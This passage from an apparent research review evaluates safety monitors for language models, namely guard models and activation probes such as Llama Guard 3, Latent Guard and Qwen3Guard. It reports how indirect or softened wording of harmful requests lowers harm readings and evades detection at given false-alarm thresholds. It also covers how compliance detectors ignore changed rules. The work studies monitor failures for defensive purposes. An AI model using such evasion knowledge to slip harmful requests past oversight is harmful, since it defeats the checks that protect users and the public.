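Zhao and colleagues reported that Latent Guard did at least as well as Llama Guard 3. Mishra and colleagues found that Llama Guard 3 did better in all 15 models. Its AUROC was higher by 0.19 overall and by 0.12 on persuasive framing, and at the matched false-alarm rate it caught 17 percentage points more of the harmful prompts. Llama Guard 3 also did better in Llorente-Saguer's comparison on plain requests.

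Much of the conflict comes from thresholds. Zhao and colleagues measured accuracy on harmful prompts that the model had failed to refuse, and they used each monitor's verdict without adjusting its threshold. Llama Guard 3 did especially badly on persuasion prompts, and Mishra and colleagues saw the same weakness in its verdicts. Of the harmful requests it flagged in plain form, it flagged only 11% when they were framed persuasively. But it still ranked harmful prompts above harmless ones almost as well, and its AUROC fell by at most 0.03. A lower threshold would have caught many of the missed requests.

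Latent Guard has the opposite problem at its published threshold, at least on some models. With Gemma-3-12B, it passed only 11% of the harmful prompts with a wrapper, but it also flagged 79% of the harmless prompts with the same kind of wrapper. Testing only on harmful prompts would miss these false alarms. The two error rates add up to 0.90, and flagging at random would give 1. Across the 15 models, the sum ranged from 0.78 to 0.96, compared with 0.50 for Llama Guard 3.

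The choice of harmless prompts matters even when researchers control the false-alarm rate. *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* set its thresholds on ordinary chat prompts and reports that a version of Latent Guard flagged 44% of indirectly worded harmful requests, while Llama Guard 3 flagged 15%. On bluntly worded requests, Llama Guard 3 flagged 94% and Latent Guard 87%. Latent Guard also had the higher AUROC on the indirect requests (0.83 against 0.70), so its lead there isn't only due to the choice of threshold. But ordinary chat prompts are easy for a monitor to recognize as harmless. When Mishra and colleagues set Latent Guard's threshold on ordinary harmless requests, it flagged 30% of their harmless reworded prompts. Llama Guard 3 flagged 37%. Neither monitor is better in general, and a developer would have to compare them on harmless traffic like their own.

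### A sense of refusal that all models share

The finding that instruction-token scores are nearly the same across models fits a shared judgment of harm. It also fits a shared sense of what chat models refuse. Mishra and colleagues acknowledge that their tests can't tell the two apart. Suppose each model's plan consists of a common part R, the tendency of chat models in general to refuse a request, and its own deviation d:

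P = R + d

A probe that read only R would give both models in a pair the same score, so Π would be zero. Holding consensus fixed would also remove most of R, because consensus is an estimate of R. So the probe would pass every test of independence from the model's decision while still measuring refusal.

Any two of the models' plans differ on 115 to 317 of the 1,048 prompts and agree on the rest. If most chat models refused the question about building a weapon in Minecraft, R would be high, and a probe that read R would flag the question in every model, including one that answered it. To a researcher, that would look like an independent judgment that the question is harmful.

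Models could acquire such a sense from similar refusal training, and some of it may come from pretraining. *Base LLMs Refuse Too*, a 2024 post, found that three base models refused 48% of harmful requests on average, compared with 90% for their chat versions. In Gemma 2 9B and Qwen 1.5 0.5B, removing the refusal direction largely stopped these refusals, which suggests that the base and chat models use a similar mechanism. Text written by ChatGPT in the pretraining data may explain some of the refusals but not all of them, because LLaMA 1 7B, whose data predate ChatGPT, also refused about half of the harmful requests, though more bluntly. Three models are a small sample, and readers of the post pointed out that the developers of the newer ones had filtered their pretraining data or may have added synthetic text. Still, learning to predict text about assistants should teach a model what assistants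 decline to do, and models trained on much the same web text would learn much the same thing.

This weakens the argument from Llorente-Saguer's probes, which still worked on base models and on models edited to stop refusing. In three of the four model families, a direction fitted on the base model also worked on the chat version, with a loss in AUROC of at most 0.010. In the fourth, Gemma-3, the loss was 0.057. So whatever the probe reads seems largely to predate chat training and doesn't depend on the model's ability to refuse. But R could be present in both kinds of model. A base model may already represent which requests an assistant would refuse, and editing a model to stop refusing doesn't necessarily remove that representation.

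Mishra and colleagues used Jev's estimate of harm as a control in place of consensus, though for another purpose. Without either control, an increase of one standard deviation in Latent Guard's score at the instruction token multiplied the odds of refusal by about 2.4. The factor was about 1.3 with Jev's estimate held fixed and 1.15 with consensus held fixed. An outside judge's estimate of harm therefore accounts for most of the connection between score and refusal that other models' refusals account for. This is some evidence that the shared part has to do with harm, but it also shows how closely harm and refusability coincide in these prompts.

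To separate them, researchers would need requests that chat models consistently refuse despite a harmless label, or consistently answer despite a harmful one. A request to summarise a missing attachment is an example of the first kind, since most models decline it and it puts nobody at risk. The fake restaurant review might be an example of the second, if most models write it. A probe that reads harm should score the review higher than the missing attachment, and a probe that reads R should score it lower. The harm labels for this test can't be based on instructions like those for WildGuardMix, which define harm by what an assistant should refuse.

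## If softer wording lowers the harm reading, who is mistaken?

If a model's harm reading depended only on what its answer would help someone do, it should be the same whether the person asked openly or indirectly. Sripad Karne tested this in *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* with 647 harmful requests from Aegis 2.0 and the benchmarks HarmBench and StrongREJECT, each in an indirect, a direct and a blunt version. A language model classified each original request as one of the three and wrote the other two.

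Language models checked every set of three versions, and two people checked 100 of the sets. The two people judged that all three versions asked for the same thing in 97% and 100% of those sets, and they picked the indirect version as the least explicit in 88% and 83%. But they put all three versions in the intended order in only 38% and 33%, where guessing would give 17%. The contrast between indirect and direct wording is therefore more reliable than the one between direct and blunt.

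### Refusals and harm readings fall together

Karne sampled eight replies from Gemma-4-31B to each version of a request and counted that version as answered if at least one reply gave the harmful help. Gemma answered 340 of the indirect requests, 71 of the direct ones and 12 of the blunt ones. It refused the blunt version of 344 requests but answered a softer version. For 297 of these, two automated graders both rated at least one answer harmful when they compared it with the original request. So the softer wording mostly hadn't made the requests themselves milder.

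Karne then set the threshold of seven monitors so that each flagged 1% of 10,000 ordinary chat prompts. At every level of explicitness, each monitor detected a larger share of the requests that Gemma refused than of those it answered. For the indirect requests, the results were:

| Monitor | Refused requests detected | Answered requests detected | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 26% | 4% | 6.4 |
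| Qwen3Guard | 55% | 26% | 2.1 |
| WildGuard | 63% | 47% | 1.4 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | 63% | 55% | 1.1 |
| Linear probe | 67% | 21% | 3.2 |
| Attention probe | 71% | 22% | 3.2 |
| Latent Guard | 66% | 24% | 2.8 |

The first four read only the text, and the other three read Gemma's activations. The ratio of 1.1 for gpt-oss-safeguard could be due to chance, but its ratio on the direct requests was 2.0.

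The table compares different requests, so severity might explain part of the gap between those refused and those answered. Gemma could be answering the milder ones, which the monitors also score lower. Karne avoided this problem by comparing each request with its own rewordings, using a harm direction built like Latent Guard's, at the last instruction token. The reading was measured in standard deviations of the scores for ordinary prompts. For the 284 requests that Gemma refused in both the direct and the blunt version but answered in the indirect one, the reading fell by 2.4 standard deviations from direct to indirect. For all 344 requests that changed from refused to answered, it fell by 3.8 between the blunt version and the softest one that Gemma answered.

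Those drops somewhat overstate the typical effect, because Karne selected the requests by the change in Gemma's behaviour. Across all 647 requests, the average reading still falls a long way, from about 4.8 for blunt wording to 3.6 for direct and 2.1 for indirect, as calculated from the paper's group averages. The indirect average is almost exactly at the threshold for a 1% false-alarm rate. Lowering the threshold helps only partly, since one that flagged 10% of ordinary prompts would still miss half of the indirect requests that Gemma answered.

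The refusal reading fell further, by 5.0 and 5.7 standard deviations on the same two groups. Zhao and colleagues found that harmful requests a model answers still look harmful at the last instruction token. In Karne's data, the harm reading for answered requests averaged only 1.2 to 1.5 at every level of explicitness, against 3.1 to 4.9 for refused ones. This is above the average for ordinary prompts, but too low for a monitor to flag if it must raise few false alarms.

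### Making a guard treat soft wording as blunt

Karne also used steering in Qwen3Guard to test whether explicitness itself affects a monitor's verdict. Using half of the requests, Karne computed an explicitness direction by subtracting the average activation for the indirect versions from the average for the blunt ones. Karne then added this direction to the guard's activations on indirect requests from the other half, choosing ones that Gemma had answered. The text stayed the same, but the share that the guard flagged rose from 26% to 100%. Random directions of the same length left it at 26% to 28%.

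The rise could have happened because the explicitness direction partly overlaps with the guard's own harm direction, so Karne removed the overlap. The steered guard still flagged 85% of the requests, although its harm reading hardly changed. An explicitness direction built from 450 prompts, all harmless, raised the flag rate to 96% and the guard's harm reading by 3.8 standard deviations.

However, Karne steered only harmful requests. If the same step made the guard flag harmless requests about gardening, the guard would be treating bluntness as harm. If the guard still didn't flag them, it would be flagging only requests that have both a harmful topic and blunt wording, which is more defensible. Karne also acknowledges that removing one harm direction doesn't remove all the information about harm.

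### What training on every wording repaired

Karne next fine-tuned Qwen3Guard on 450 of the requests and tested it on the other 197. Gemma had answered the indirect version of 105 of those 197. Karne reset the threshold for each version of the guard so that it flagged 1% of ordinary chat prompts. In the table below, the first column of results covers harmful indirect requests, the second covers harmless indirect requests, and the last covers the safe prompts in XSTest.

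| Training data | Answered indirect requests detected | False alarms on indirect harmless requests | False alarms on XSTest |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 24% | 0.6% | 0.4% |
| Harmful requests in original wording | 42% | 0.2% | 13.7% |
| Harmful requests in all three wordings | 98% | 16.1% | 11.2% |
| Harmful and harmless requests in all three wordings | 89% | 1.1% | 9.4% |

The guard that reached 98% detection also flagged 16.1% of harmless requests in indirect wording. All the indirect wording in its training set was harmful, so it had learned to treat indirectness as a sign of harm. When Karne gave the harmless prompts the same three wordings, this figure fell to 1.1%, and detection fell to 89%. The guard still raised many more false alarms on harmless requests with alarming words than it had before training. A further version was also trained on requests of this kind and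 penalised for changing its scores on harmless text. Its false-alarm rate on XSTest fell to 4.8%, and its detection rate was 88%.

Training a guard on safe prompts that merely sound harmful can make it detect fewer harmful requests. Karne added 1,350 such prompts from OR-Bench to training data that had the harmful requests in their original wording, and detection fell to 4%. The safe prompts tend to be indirect, so the guard apparently learned to treat indirect wording as safe.

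These results suggest that a guard can link a style of wording to either label, depending on the training data. They also show that the text of an indirect request usually contains enough information to identify it as harmful, at least when it comes from a familiar benchmark. But the harmful and harmless requests still came from different sources and covered different topics, so the 89% doesn't show that the guard learned to judge what an answer would help someone do. Karne trained only guard models and didn't retrain the probes on Gemma.

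### Three explanations

The score may fall because the probe's direction partly tracks blunt wording. The probe was trained on openly harmful examples, so a softer request scores lower even if the model's judgment of its harm is unchanged. In that case, anyone who calls the score the model's judgment is mistaken.

Alternatively, the model's own concept of harm may include explicitness, so that an openly harmful request counts as more harmful than a softly worded one. The probe would then be reading the model correctly, but the model's concept would differ from that of the annotators, who gave all three versions the same label. Whether the model is mistaken would depend on whose concept it was supposed to learn.

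Blunt wording may also be evidence of what the user intends. Suppose 1,000 people ask about a dangerous topic and 200 of them intend harm. If 20% of those 200 and 1% of the other 800 use blunt wording, then 40 of the 48 blunt requests, or 83%, come from people who intend harm. Among the remaining 952 requests the share is 17%, only slightly below the 20% for the whole group. A good judge of intent would raise its estimate a lot for blunt wording and lower it only a little for soft wording, so the only people mistaken would be those who expected both wordings to get the same score.

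The explanations make different predictions:

| Test | The probe reads a surface cue | The model's concept includes explicitness | Blunt wording is evidence of intent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word a harmless request more bluntly | Score rises | Score stays low | Score stays low |
| Ask the model whether answering the soft version could cause harm | As likely to say yes as for the blunt version | Less likely to say yes | As likely to say yes as for the blunt version |
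| State the user's purpose clearly in every version | Score still depends on wording | Score still depends on wording | Scores become similar |

Researchers haven't run all of these tests on one model. For guard models, the first explanation is well supported, because a direction built from harmless text was enough to change most verdicts, and training could attach indirect wording to either label. For Gemma, a surface cue in the probe can't be the whole explanation, because Gemma's refusals fell along with the probe's score. Either refusal depends on the same cue, or the model's judgment of the request changed.

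The third explanation is harder to dismiss than Karne's description of the experiment suggests. Karne says the three versions hold intent fixed, but the instructions allowed the blunt versions to state that the act was illegal, name the victim, or say that the user wanted to get away with it. The direct versions couldn't include any of this, and the indirect ones could use a fictional setting or an innocent pretext. So the versions evidently differed in what they suggested about the person asking. The human annotators didn't check for this difference, only whether the versions asked for the same thing, with the same target and the same kind of help.

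People also respond to explicitness, though apparently less than text guards do. In *What the Guard Misses, the Robot Executes*, Karne and Balaji (2026) wrote instructions for ordinary kitchen tasks and added a harmful reason to each. They kept the task the same but stated the reason indirectly, directly or bluntly. Human annotators recognised harmful intent in 82% of the indirect versions, 96% of the direct ones and 100% of the blunt ones. Three text guards flagged at most 6% of the indirect versions and at least 92% of the blunt ones.

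This comparison slightly favors the annotators, since they also saw harm in 10% of the harmless instructions, while the guards flagged none. But when Karne and Balaji lowered the guards' thresholds, most guards still missed at least half of the indirect harmful runs until they were flagging about 10% of harmless robot instructions. If blunt wording is evidence of intent, the guards seem to give it far too much weight. The same may be true of Gemma's harm reading, but nobody has compared it with people's estimates of intent.

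A more mundane possibility is that models understand indirect requests less well. In *Lost in the Request* (2026), a study of email agents, indirect phrasing lowered performance on harmless tasks in all six combinations of three models and two systems, and the drop was statistically significant in five. Gemma must have eventually understood most of the indirect harmful requests, because it complied with them. But it might have worked out what the user wanted only while writing the reply, after the token where Karne took the harm reading.

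*Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* uses the opposite design to Karne's. Its requests share a similar form, but their aim changes over five levels from clearly benign to clearly harmful. Researchers could apply one probe to both sets of requests and compare how much the score changes with aim and with wording.

### When does an activation represent harm?

We can call the harm reading mistaken only if we suppose that it represents harm. A thermometer that reads 15 °C in a 20 °C room is wrong because it is supposed to show the temperature, whereas mercury at the same height in an unmarked tube wouldn't be wrong about anything.

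In *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, Harding (2023) sets out three criteria for saying that a model's activations represent a property. The activations must carry information about the property, the model must use that information in its task, and it must be possible for an activation to misrepresent the property. Harding draws these from the philosophy of cognitive science and treats them as parts of a theory of representation, not as a strict definition.

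A probe that works on unseen examples is enough to meet the information criterion. If Z is the label and h the activation, the information they share is

I(Z; h) = H(Z) − H(Z | h)

where H(Z) is the uncertainty about the label and H(Z | h) is the uncertainty that remains once the activation is known. The probe's average prediction error, measured as cross-entropy, can't be lower than H(Z | h). With equal numbers of harmful and harmless requests, H(Z) is 1 bit, so a probe with an average error of 0.2 bits shows that the activations carry at least 0.8 bits about the label.

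Harm readings meet this criterion easily. The linear probe on Gemma distinguished even Karne's indirect requests from ordinary prompts with an AUROC of 0.91. But when the model refuses exactly the harmful requests, its activations carry as much information about refusal as about harm, so the criterion doesn't settle which property they represent. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) also found that linguistic properties can meet the criterion even when the model has no use for them.

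The use criterion is harder to meet. Harding asks researchers to remove the information about one property while leaving the others unchanged, and to check that the output gets worse in the expected way. If a model loses the information that a noun is singular, it should give "is" and "are" similar probabilities as the next word. If it switches from "is" to "was" with high probability, the intervention has probably disturbed something else.

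Reply inversion is partial evidence that some models use the harm direction, because steering changes what they say about harm. But a full test would have to keep the topic, the explicitness and the refusal plan unchanged. In Karne's experiment on Qwen3Guard, a step along the explicitness direction also raised the harm reading by 3.3 standard deviations. A researcher who found that step while looking for harm could have credited the whole effect to harm. The use criterion is therefore partly met, for a few models and one kind of question.

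### Could the harm reading be wrong?

*Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) explains that, on the philosopher Fred Dretske's account, a state can carry the information that something is true only if it is true. Smoke can't carry the information that there is a fire if there isn't one. An account of representation that allows for mistakes therefore needs either a looser notion of information or something in addition to information.

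Harding gives an experimental test for misrepresentation. Researchers change an activation so that probes for a property give the correct label, without changing its other properties, and check whether the model does better at its task. If it does, the original activation misrepresented the input.

To test this for harm, researchers could take an indirect request that Gemma answers and raise its harm reading to the level of the blunt version, without making the request seem blunter or directly strengthening Gemma's tendency to refuse. If Gemma then classified the request as harmful, this would be good evidence that its earlier representation of the request was wrong. Nobody seems to have done this. Karne's steering of Qwen3Guard comes closest, since it corrected all the missed requests in the test. But it changed explicitness along with harm, and the correction mostly remained when the harm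 component was removed. Every request in the test was also harmful, so any intervention that made the guard flag more requests would have counted as an improvement.

Even a perfect version of this experiment needs someone to decide which label is correct and what counts as doing better, which is why Harding defines representation relative to a task. If the task is to withhold help that could cause harm, Gemma does badly on the indirect requests, and a low harm reading may be why. If the task is to predict which requests a chat assistant will refuse, the low reading is accurate, because assistants refuse indirect requests less often.

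Training might settle which task is relevant, since many philosophers hold that what a state represents depends on what the system was selected or trained to do. But a language model is trained in several stages with different objectives, and Harding notes that this makes the task hard to identify. Pretraining rewards predicting what people write, including what they call harmful. Refusal training rewards refusing whatever the developer's data marks as unacceptable. If most of those examples were bluntly worded, training may have rewarded a different concept from the one the developer meant to teach.

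*Representation in large language models* (2025) accepts criteria much like Harding's first two but rejects the third. It argues that representation and misrepresentation don't explain success and failure by themselves, so a test for representation needn't include the possibility of error. On this view, Gemma's activations could represent harm even if nobody can say when they misrepresent it. That may suit a general theory of language models, but it does little to help a developer decide whether to trust a low score.

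### Consistency under rewording

In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) set out four requirements for an internal state to be enough like a belief about what is true: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. A state can meet each of them to a greater or lesser degree. Coherence applies directly to Karne's result because it includes giving the same answer to sentences with the same meaning. In earlier work, Herrmann and Levinstein tested probes that seemed to detect whether a model believed a statement, and found that accuracy fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60% once some of the statements contained "not".

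Coherence requires equal harm readings only for requests that mean the same thing. The three versions of a request ask for nearly the same help, but they differ much more as evidence about the user. The average drop from 4.8 to 2.1 standard deviations is therefore far too large for a coherent reading if the probe is supposed to measure the harm an answer could do, but the reading could be quite coherent if the probe is supposed to measure the user's intent. Most datasets of harmful requests don't separate potential harm from intent.

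A similar problem affects accuracy. Herrmann and Levinstein considered requiring only that a model's beliefs be reasonable given its evidence. They chose accuracy because it is easier to test and because true beliefs better explain why a model performs well. That is sensible for factual statements, but a reasonable judgment about an indirect request can be wrong. A model could reasonably judge that a user who mentions a novel is probably writing one, even if that user is not. A benchmark that labels the request harmful would count that judgment as an error.

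They also warn that accuracy can't distinguish truth from properties that coincide with it in the data, such as being easy to verify online. In harm data, explicitness coincides with harm in the same way. Uniformity requires the same representation across subjects. Harm directions meet this standard only loosely, because they differ between categories such as privacy and violence.

The harm reading is therefore accurate on openly harmful and ordinary requests, but the evidence that the model uses this signal is incomplete. The reading is also not very coherent if we accept the annotators' view that the softer and original wordings are equivalent. These results support calling it a useful signal related to harm, but not the model's belief about whether a request is harmful.

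### Whose opinion does a probe find without labels?

If the annotators' labels are part of the problem, it's tempting to train a probe without any labels. Contrast-consistent search is a method that tries to find what a model knows in this way. It takes a question, adds "yes" to make one text and "no" to make another, and gives the activations for both to a probe. If the probe assigns them probabilities p⁺ and p⁻, training minimises

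[p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The first term is zero when the two probabilities sum to 1, as they should for a statement and its negation. The second term penalizes giving both a probability of one half. The hope was that little in a model besides its knowledge would have this structure.

*Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2023) proved that a probe can reach zero loss by tracking any yes-or-no property of the question. For example, a probe could give p⁺ = 1 and p⁻ = 0 when the question contains the word "banana", and the reverse when it doesn't. The probabilities always add up to 1 and the smaller one is always 0, so both terms of the loss are zero. The same would hold for "the request is harmful", "a typical assistant would refuse it" and "the request is blunt", so the loss alone would not favor the first over the others.

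Their experiments show that this can happen. They gave the language model Chinchilla-70B movie reviews and added, at random, that a character called Alice thought the review was positive or negative. The prompt described Alice as an expert whose answers everyone copied. Probes trained without labels mostly learned to predict Alice's opinion instead of whether the review was positive. In a subtler test, earlier examples in the prompt showed Alice giving wrong answers about companies because she disliked capitalism. Almost half of the probes trained by contrast-consistent search then predicted Alice's wrong answers on new questions about companies. The others predicted the right answers, although the probes differed only in their random starting values. Two other unsupervised methods still gave accurate answers in that test.

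Farquhar and colleagues caution that a probe in the first experiment could have succeeded by checking whether Alice's answer matched the answer at the end of the prompt, without representing anyone's opinion. Logistic regression with the correct labels worked well throughout their experiments, so the right answer was still in the activations, though it wasn't the most prominent feature.

Language models learn from text written by people who disagree about what is harmful, and representing several of these views would help them predict that text. A model might represent what a strict moderator would object to, what a typical user would object to, and what an AI assistant would refuse. A probe trained without labels could find any of these, and in a conversation with an assistant, the assistant's view may be the most prominent.

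Training a probe on labels favors the view that best fits the annotators' judgments, which rules out some of these views but doesn't identify the model's own, if it has one. As Farquhar and colleagues point out, there is currently no well-defined way to establish what a model knows, as opposed to what people know or think it knows. Researchers studying factual knowledge can at least start with questions that the model almost certainly answers correctly. The equivalent for harm is blunt requests, because nearly everyone agrees about them. A probe trained on blunt requests could therefore follow any of these views, which can diverge on indirect requests. If it follows the model's prediction of what an assistant would refuse, its score should fall as the wording softens, and it would be correct about assistants even where it disagrees with the annotators' labels.

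## Does a probe's verdict change when the policy changes?

Karne changed the wording of a request and kept its label, but a test can also keep the wording and change the rule that determines the label. Suppose a company has kept some personal data for 400 days. This breaks a rule that requires deletion within 90 days, but it would be allowed if the limit were 500. A detector that applies the rule should change its verdict when the limit changes from 90 days to 500. If it flags the case both times, it is responding to the case alone, perhaps because keeping data for 400 days sounds bad.

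Sadhu, Sengupta and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?*, use the 400-day case to introduce what they call rule blindness. A deployed guard model flagged the case under the 90-day rule, and still flagged it when they replaced that rule with an unrelated one or removed it. They report that deleting or swapping the rule did not change the accuracy of any guard or activation probe they tested.

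### Deleting and swapping the rule

Their own probe is the difference between the mean activations for compliant and violating cases, mainly on Llama-3.2-1B. Each input is a rule followed by a scenario, and the probe reads the last token. The cases cover 20 domains, from data protection to the content rules of online platforms. Many of the original case descriptions gave away the outcome, for example by mentioning a fine, so the researchers removed that part.

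| Input | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Correct rule and scenario | 0.952 |
| Scenario without a rule | 0.955 |
| Shuffled rule and scenario | 0.955 |
| Rule from another domain and scenario | 0.955 |
| Correct rule without a scenario | 0.563 |

On four larger models, deleting the rule behind the original labels lowered the average AUROC by at most 0.004, which means that the probe agrees with those labels about as well when the rule is missing.

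This test is weaker than it looks, because Sadhu and colleagues trained a new probe for each row of the table and kept the original labels. Rules from the wrong domain don't help predict those labels, so a probe trained with such rules would likely learn to ignore them. The results therefore show that the scenario alone predicts these labels, but not whether a probe could apply a rule on data that required it. Deleting a rule also leaves the correct verdict unclear, since keeping data for 400 days might violate some other rule.

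The scenario seems to predict the labels largely through its tone. A direction that Sadhu and colleagues fitted to positive and negative film reviews separated violating from compliant cases with an average AUROC of 0.914. Their probe clearly beat the best simple baseline in 11 of the 20 domains, and their preset target was 12.

### Two rules and two cases

A better test changes the rule so that the correct answer reverses. The researchers first paired each of 208 scenarios with one rule that allowed the conduct and one that prohibited it. The original probe scored 0.502, which is chance. Logistic regression trained on such pairs reached 0.87 to 0.94, but it could have learned just to recognise permissive rules, since every scenario was compliant under its permissive rule.

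They therefore built a benchmark that crosses two rules with two cases. In one example, a bank may use simplified checks on dormant accounts below a limit, and the limit depends on the type of account:

| | Retail account holding $2,500 | Institutional account holding $2,500 |
|---|---|---|
| Limits of $1,000 for retail and $5,000 for institutional | Violation | Compliant |
| Limits of $5,000 for retail and $1,000 for institutional | Compliant | Violation |

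The benchmark has 200 sets of four items. Within each set, each rule and each case appears once with each label, so neither the rule nor the case predicts the label by itself. The labels follow from comparing two numbers, so annotators have no room to disagree.

A detector that weighs the rule and the case separately can't solve any of these sets. Suppose its score is r + c, where r depends only on the rule and c only on the case. The two violations have a total score of

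(r₁ + c₁) + (r₂ + c₂)

and the two compliant combinations have a total of

(r₁ + c₂) + (r₂ + c₁)

These totals are equal, so no threshold can separate both violations from both compliant combinations. Such a detector gets at most three of the four right. Random guessing would get all four right 1 time in 16, or 6.25% of the time.

| Detector | AUROC | Sets with all four verdicts correct |
|---|---|---|
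| Word counts | 0.500 | 0% |
| Original probe, on three models | 0.50 to 0.54 | 0% to 3.5% |
| Best probe trained on this benchmark | 0.670 | 11.0% |
| Llama Guard 3 and Qwen3Guard | 0.50 to 0.52 | 0% to 0.5% |
| Latent Policy Guard | 0.535 | 1.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, answering in one token | 0.507 | 0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, reasoning step by step | 0.849 | 74.4% |

A linear probe doesn't have to fail the way word counts do, because the model's layers can combine the rule with the case before the probe reads the activation. A probe trained on the benchmark could have found the result if the model had already compared the balance with the right limit. Such probes stayed at chance on the 1-billion-parameter model and reached 0.616 and 0.670 on two 8-billion-parameter models, so the comparison was at best faintly readable in those activations.

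The same Llama model did far better when it could write out its reasoning. Sadhu and colleagues tested this on only 40 of the sets, with one prompt and much more computation. The 95% interval for the share of sets solved is 59% to 85%. They conclude that the benchmark is solvable, but not that reasoning is necessary. All the models in the table have at most 8 billion parameters, and a larger one might make the comparison before it writes anything. Another useful test would be to train a probe on the activations after the reasoning, when the model has stated the relevant limit.

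The benchmark is also narrower than most harm policies, because every label depends on a numerical limit that varies with some category. A monitor could fail on this benchmark and still respond when a developer adds, say, a ban on financial advice. Nobody has built a crossed benchmark for that kind of change.

### Guards that never get the rule, and one that cites it

Llama Guard 3 and Qwen3Guard have built-in categories of harm and never receive the rule in these tests, so their scores can't show that they would ignore the rule if they were given it. The same is true of most harm probes, which read a request with no policy attached. These probes get their policy from their training labels, and it stays fixed until someone retrains them.

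Latent Policy Guard, a model with 4 billion parameters, does receive the rule, so its failure is more informative. Sadhu and colleagues gave it 200 violations from the crossed benchmark, each with a list containing the violated rule and four irrelevant ones. The guard flagged 182 of the violations. When the researchers replaced the violated rule with its counterpart, which permits the conduct, only 7.1% of those verdicts changed to safe. Yet when the violated rule was on the list, the guard correctly cited its position 91% to 95% of the time.

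Shuffling the list changed about 7.5% of the verdicts, so reversing the relevant rule had no more effect than reordering the rules. Removing the violated rule changed 44.5% of the verdicts to safe, so the general claim about deleting rules is too strong for this guard. The guard apparently responds to whether a relevant rule is present, but hardly at all to what that rule allows.

Sadhu and colleagues also tried to build a probe that had to use the rule, by fitting it to contrasts in which the rule varied. Its AUROC was 0.605, below that of randomly chosen directions in 19 of the 20 domains.

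### From safety data to compliance data

A probe that can't take a new rule as input could still work under most policies if it had learned a general concept of wrongdoing. Sadhu and colleagues tested this with 11 datasets, four on compliance with regulations or professional codes and seven on safety. Like Fomin, they left out one dataset at a time, fitting a single direction to the other ten. The average AUROC on the left-out datasets was 0.728, the same as for a word-count classifier tested in the same way.

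Despite the tie, the two methods scored very differently on individual sets of data. On the main compliance dataset, OmniCompliance, the probe scored 0.783 and the word counts 0.523. On questions about legal ethics, the probe scored 0.549 and the word counts 0.865. The two methods evidently use different information, and neither is reliable on unfamiliar data.

When the researchers left out all the safety datasets or all the compliance datasets, transfer to the missing group fell to 0.55 and 0.48, close to chance. The individual results don't fit well with the idea that models represent unsafe content and rule-breaking separately, which these averages might suggest. Directions fitted to one safety dataset averaged about 0.74 on OmniCompliance. On the other three compliance datasets, which test professional codes in finance, law and medicine, they averaged about 0.43, so they tended to rank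 violations below compliant answers. The direction fitted to OmniCompliance scored only 0.40 to 0.60 on those three. OmniCompliance therefore has more in common with the safety data than with the other compliance data, possibly because of its format.

In either case, a developer can't assume that a probe for unsafe content will detect violations of a professional code. The threshold may also need to be reset, even where the direction still works. Sadhu and colleagues found false-alarm rates of 77% to 94% when they reused a threshold set on other domains.

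### Can a prompt tell the probe what to look for?

Another way to give a probe a policy is to name the policy in the model's input. Tillman and Mossing (2025), in *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring*, call this prompted probing. They gave GPT-4o a passage, asked it whether the passage contained harassment or violence, and trained a linear probe on the activation just before the answer. Experts had labelled the 2,610 passages for each category.

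The question made the probe more accurate, especially when there were few labelled examples. It also helped, or at least didn't reduce accuracy, when the researchers trained the probe on English passages and tested it on other languages, or trained it on single messages and tested it on conversations. Tillman and Mossing suggest that the question leads the model to gather information about the named category at the last token. Their experiment doesn't show which part of the question is responsible, because every version named the real category.

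David and Fomin separated the parts by comparing different endings added to the request, each with its own probe tested on datasets left out of training. The table gives the average change in AUROC compared with no ending, in hundredths:

| Ending | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3.5-9B | Gemma-4-12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| An unrelated fact | −0.1 | +0.1 | +1.3 |
| Read the message carefully | −0.4 | +0.8 | +0.6 |
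| Classify it by length | −1.6 | +1.2 | +3.1 |
| Classify it as A or B | +3.6 | +1.2 | +2.7 |
| Classify it as malicious or benign | +3.8 | +0.6 | +3.2 |

On Llama and Gemma, the meaningless labels "A" and "B" did about as well as the real categories. On Gemma, asking about length also did about as well. Qwen gained little from any ending, probably because its probe was already close to the maximum.

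The real categories did help at a strict threshold. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, naming them raised the detection rate on Llama by 20 percentage points, while "A" and "B" lowered it by 8. On Gemma, the real categories raised it by 24 points and "A" and "B" raised it by 18. David and Fomin treat the sizes of these changes as uncertain because so few harmless requests determine the threshold, but the real categories did better than "A" and "B" on all nine datasets for both models.

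If the ending determined which policy the probe applied, "A" and "B" should have ranked requests much worse than they did. The probe must learn from its training labels which requests count as malicious, and the ending mostly makes that distinction easier to read. On Gemma, the malicious directions from different datasets had an average cosine similarity of 0.18 with no ending and about 0.90 with the classification endings.

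Neither study tests whether a probe's verdicts change to match a new policy. Tillman and Mossing trained separate probes for harassment and violence, and David and Fomin used the same malicious and benign labels throughout. To test this, researchers could train one probe on several policies, naming the relevant policy in each input, and then evaluate it on inputs that name a policy it has never seen. They could take the cases from the crossed benchmark.

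Asking the model directly avoids this limitation, since a developer can add a new category to the question without collecting labels. Tillman and Mossing found this a strong baseline, although probes beat it once they had enough training data. But a one-word answer can also be insensitive to the rule, as the Llama result on the crossed benchmark shows.

### Probes in use, and one built for use

Probes that companies use or plan to use are trained for a particular policy. Three recent systems differ in what they monitor and in what their tests count as harm:

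| Developer | What the probe monitors | Source of the training labels | Harm in the main test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | Requests for help with cyberattacks | Security experts, plus synthetic conversations | The request is an attack |
| Anthropic | Whole exchanges about weapons of mass destruction | Synthetic data based on written rules, scored by a Claude classifier | The reply gives enough harmful detail |
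| Reflection AI | Each step of an agent's session, for cyber misuse | A language-model judge with a fixed policy | The judge labels the step harmful |

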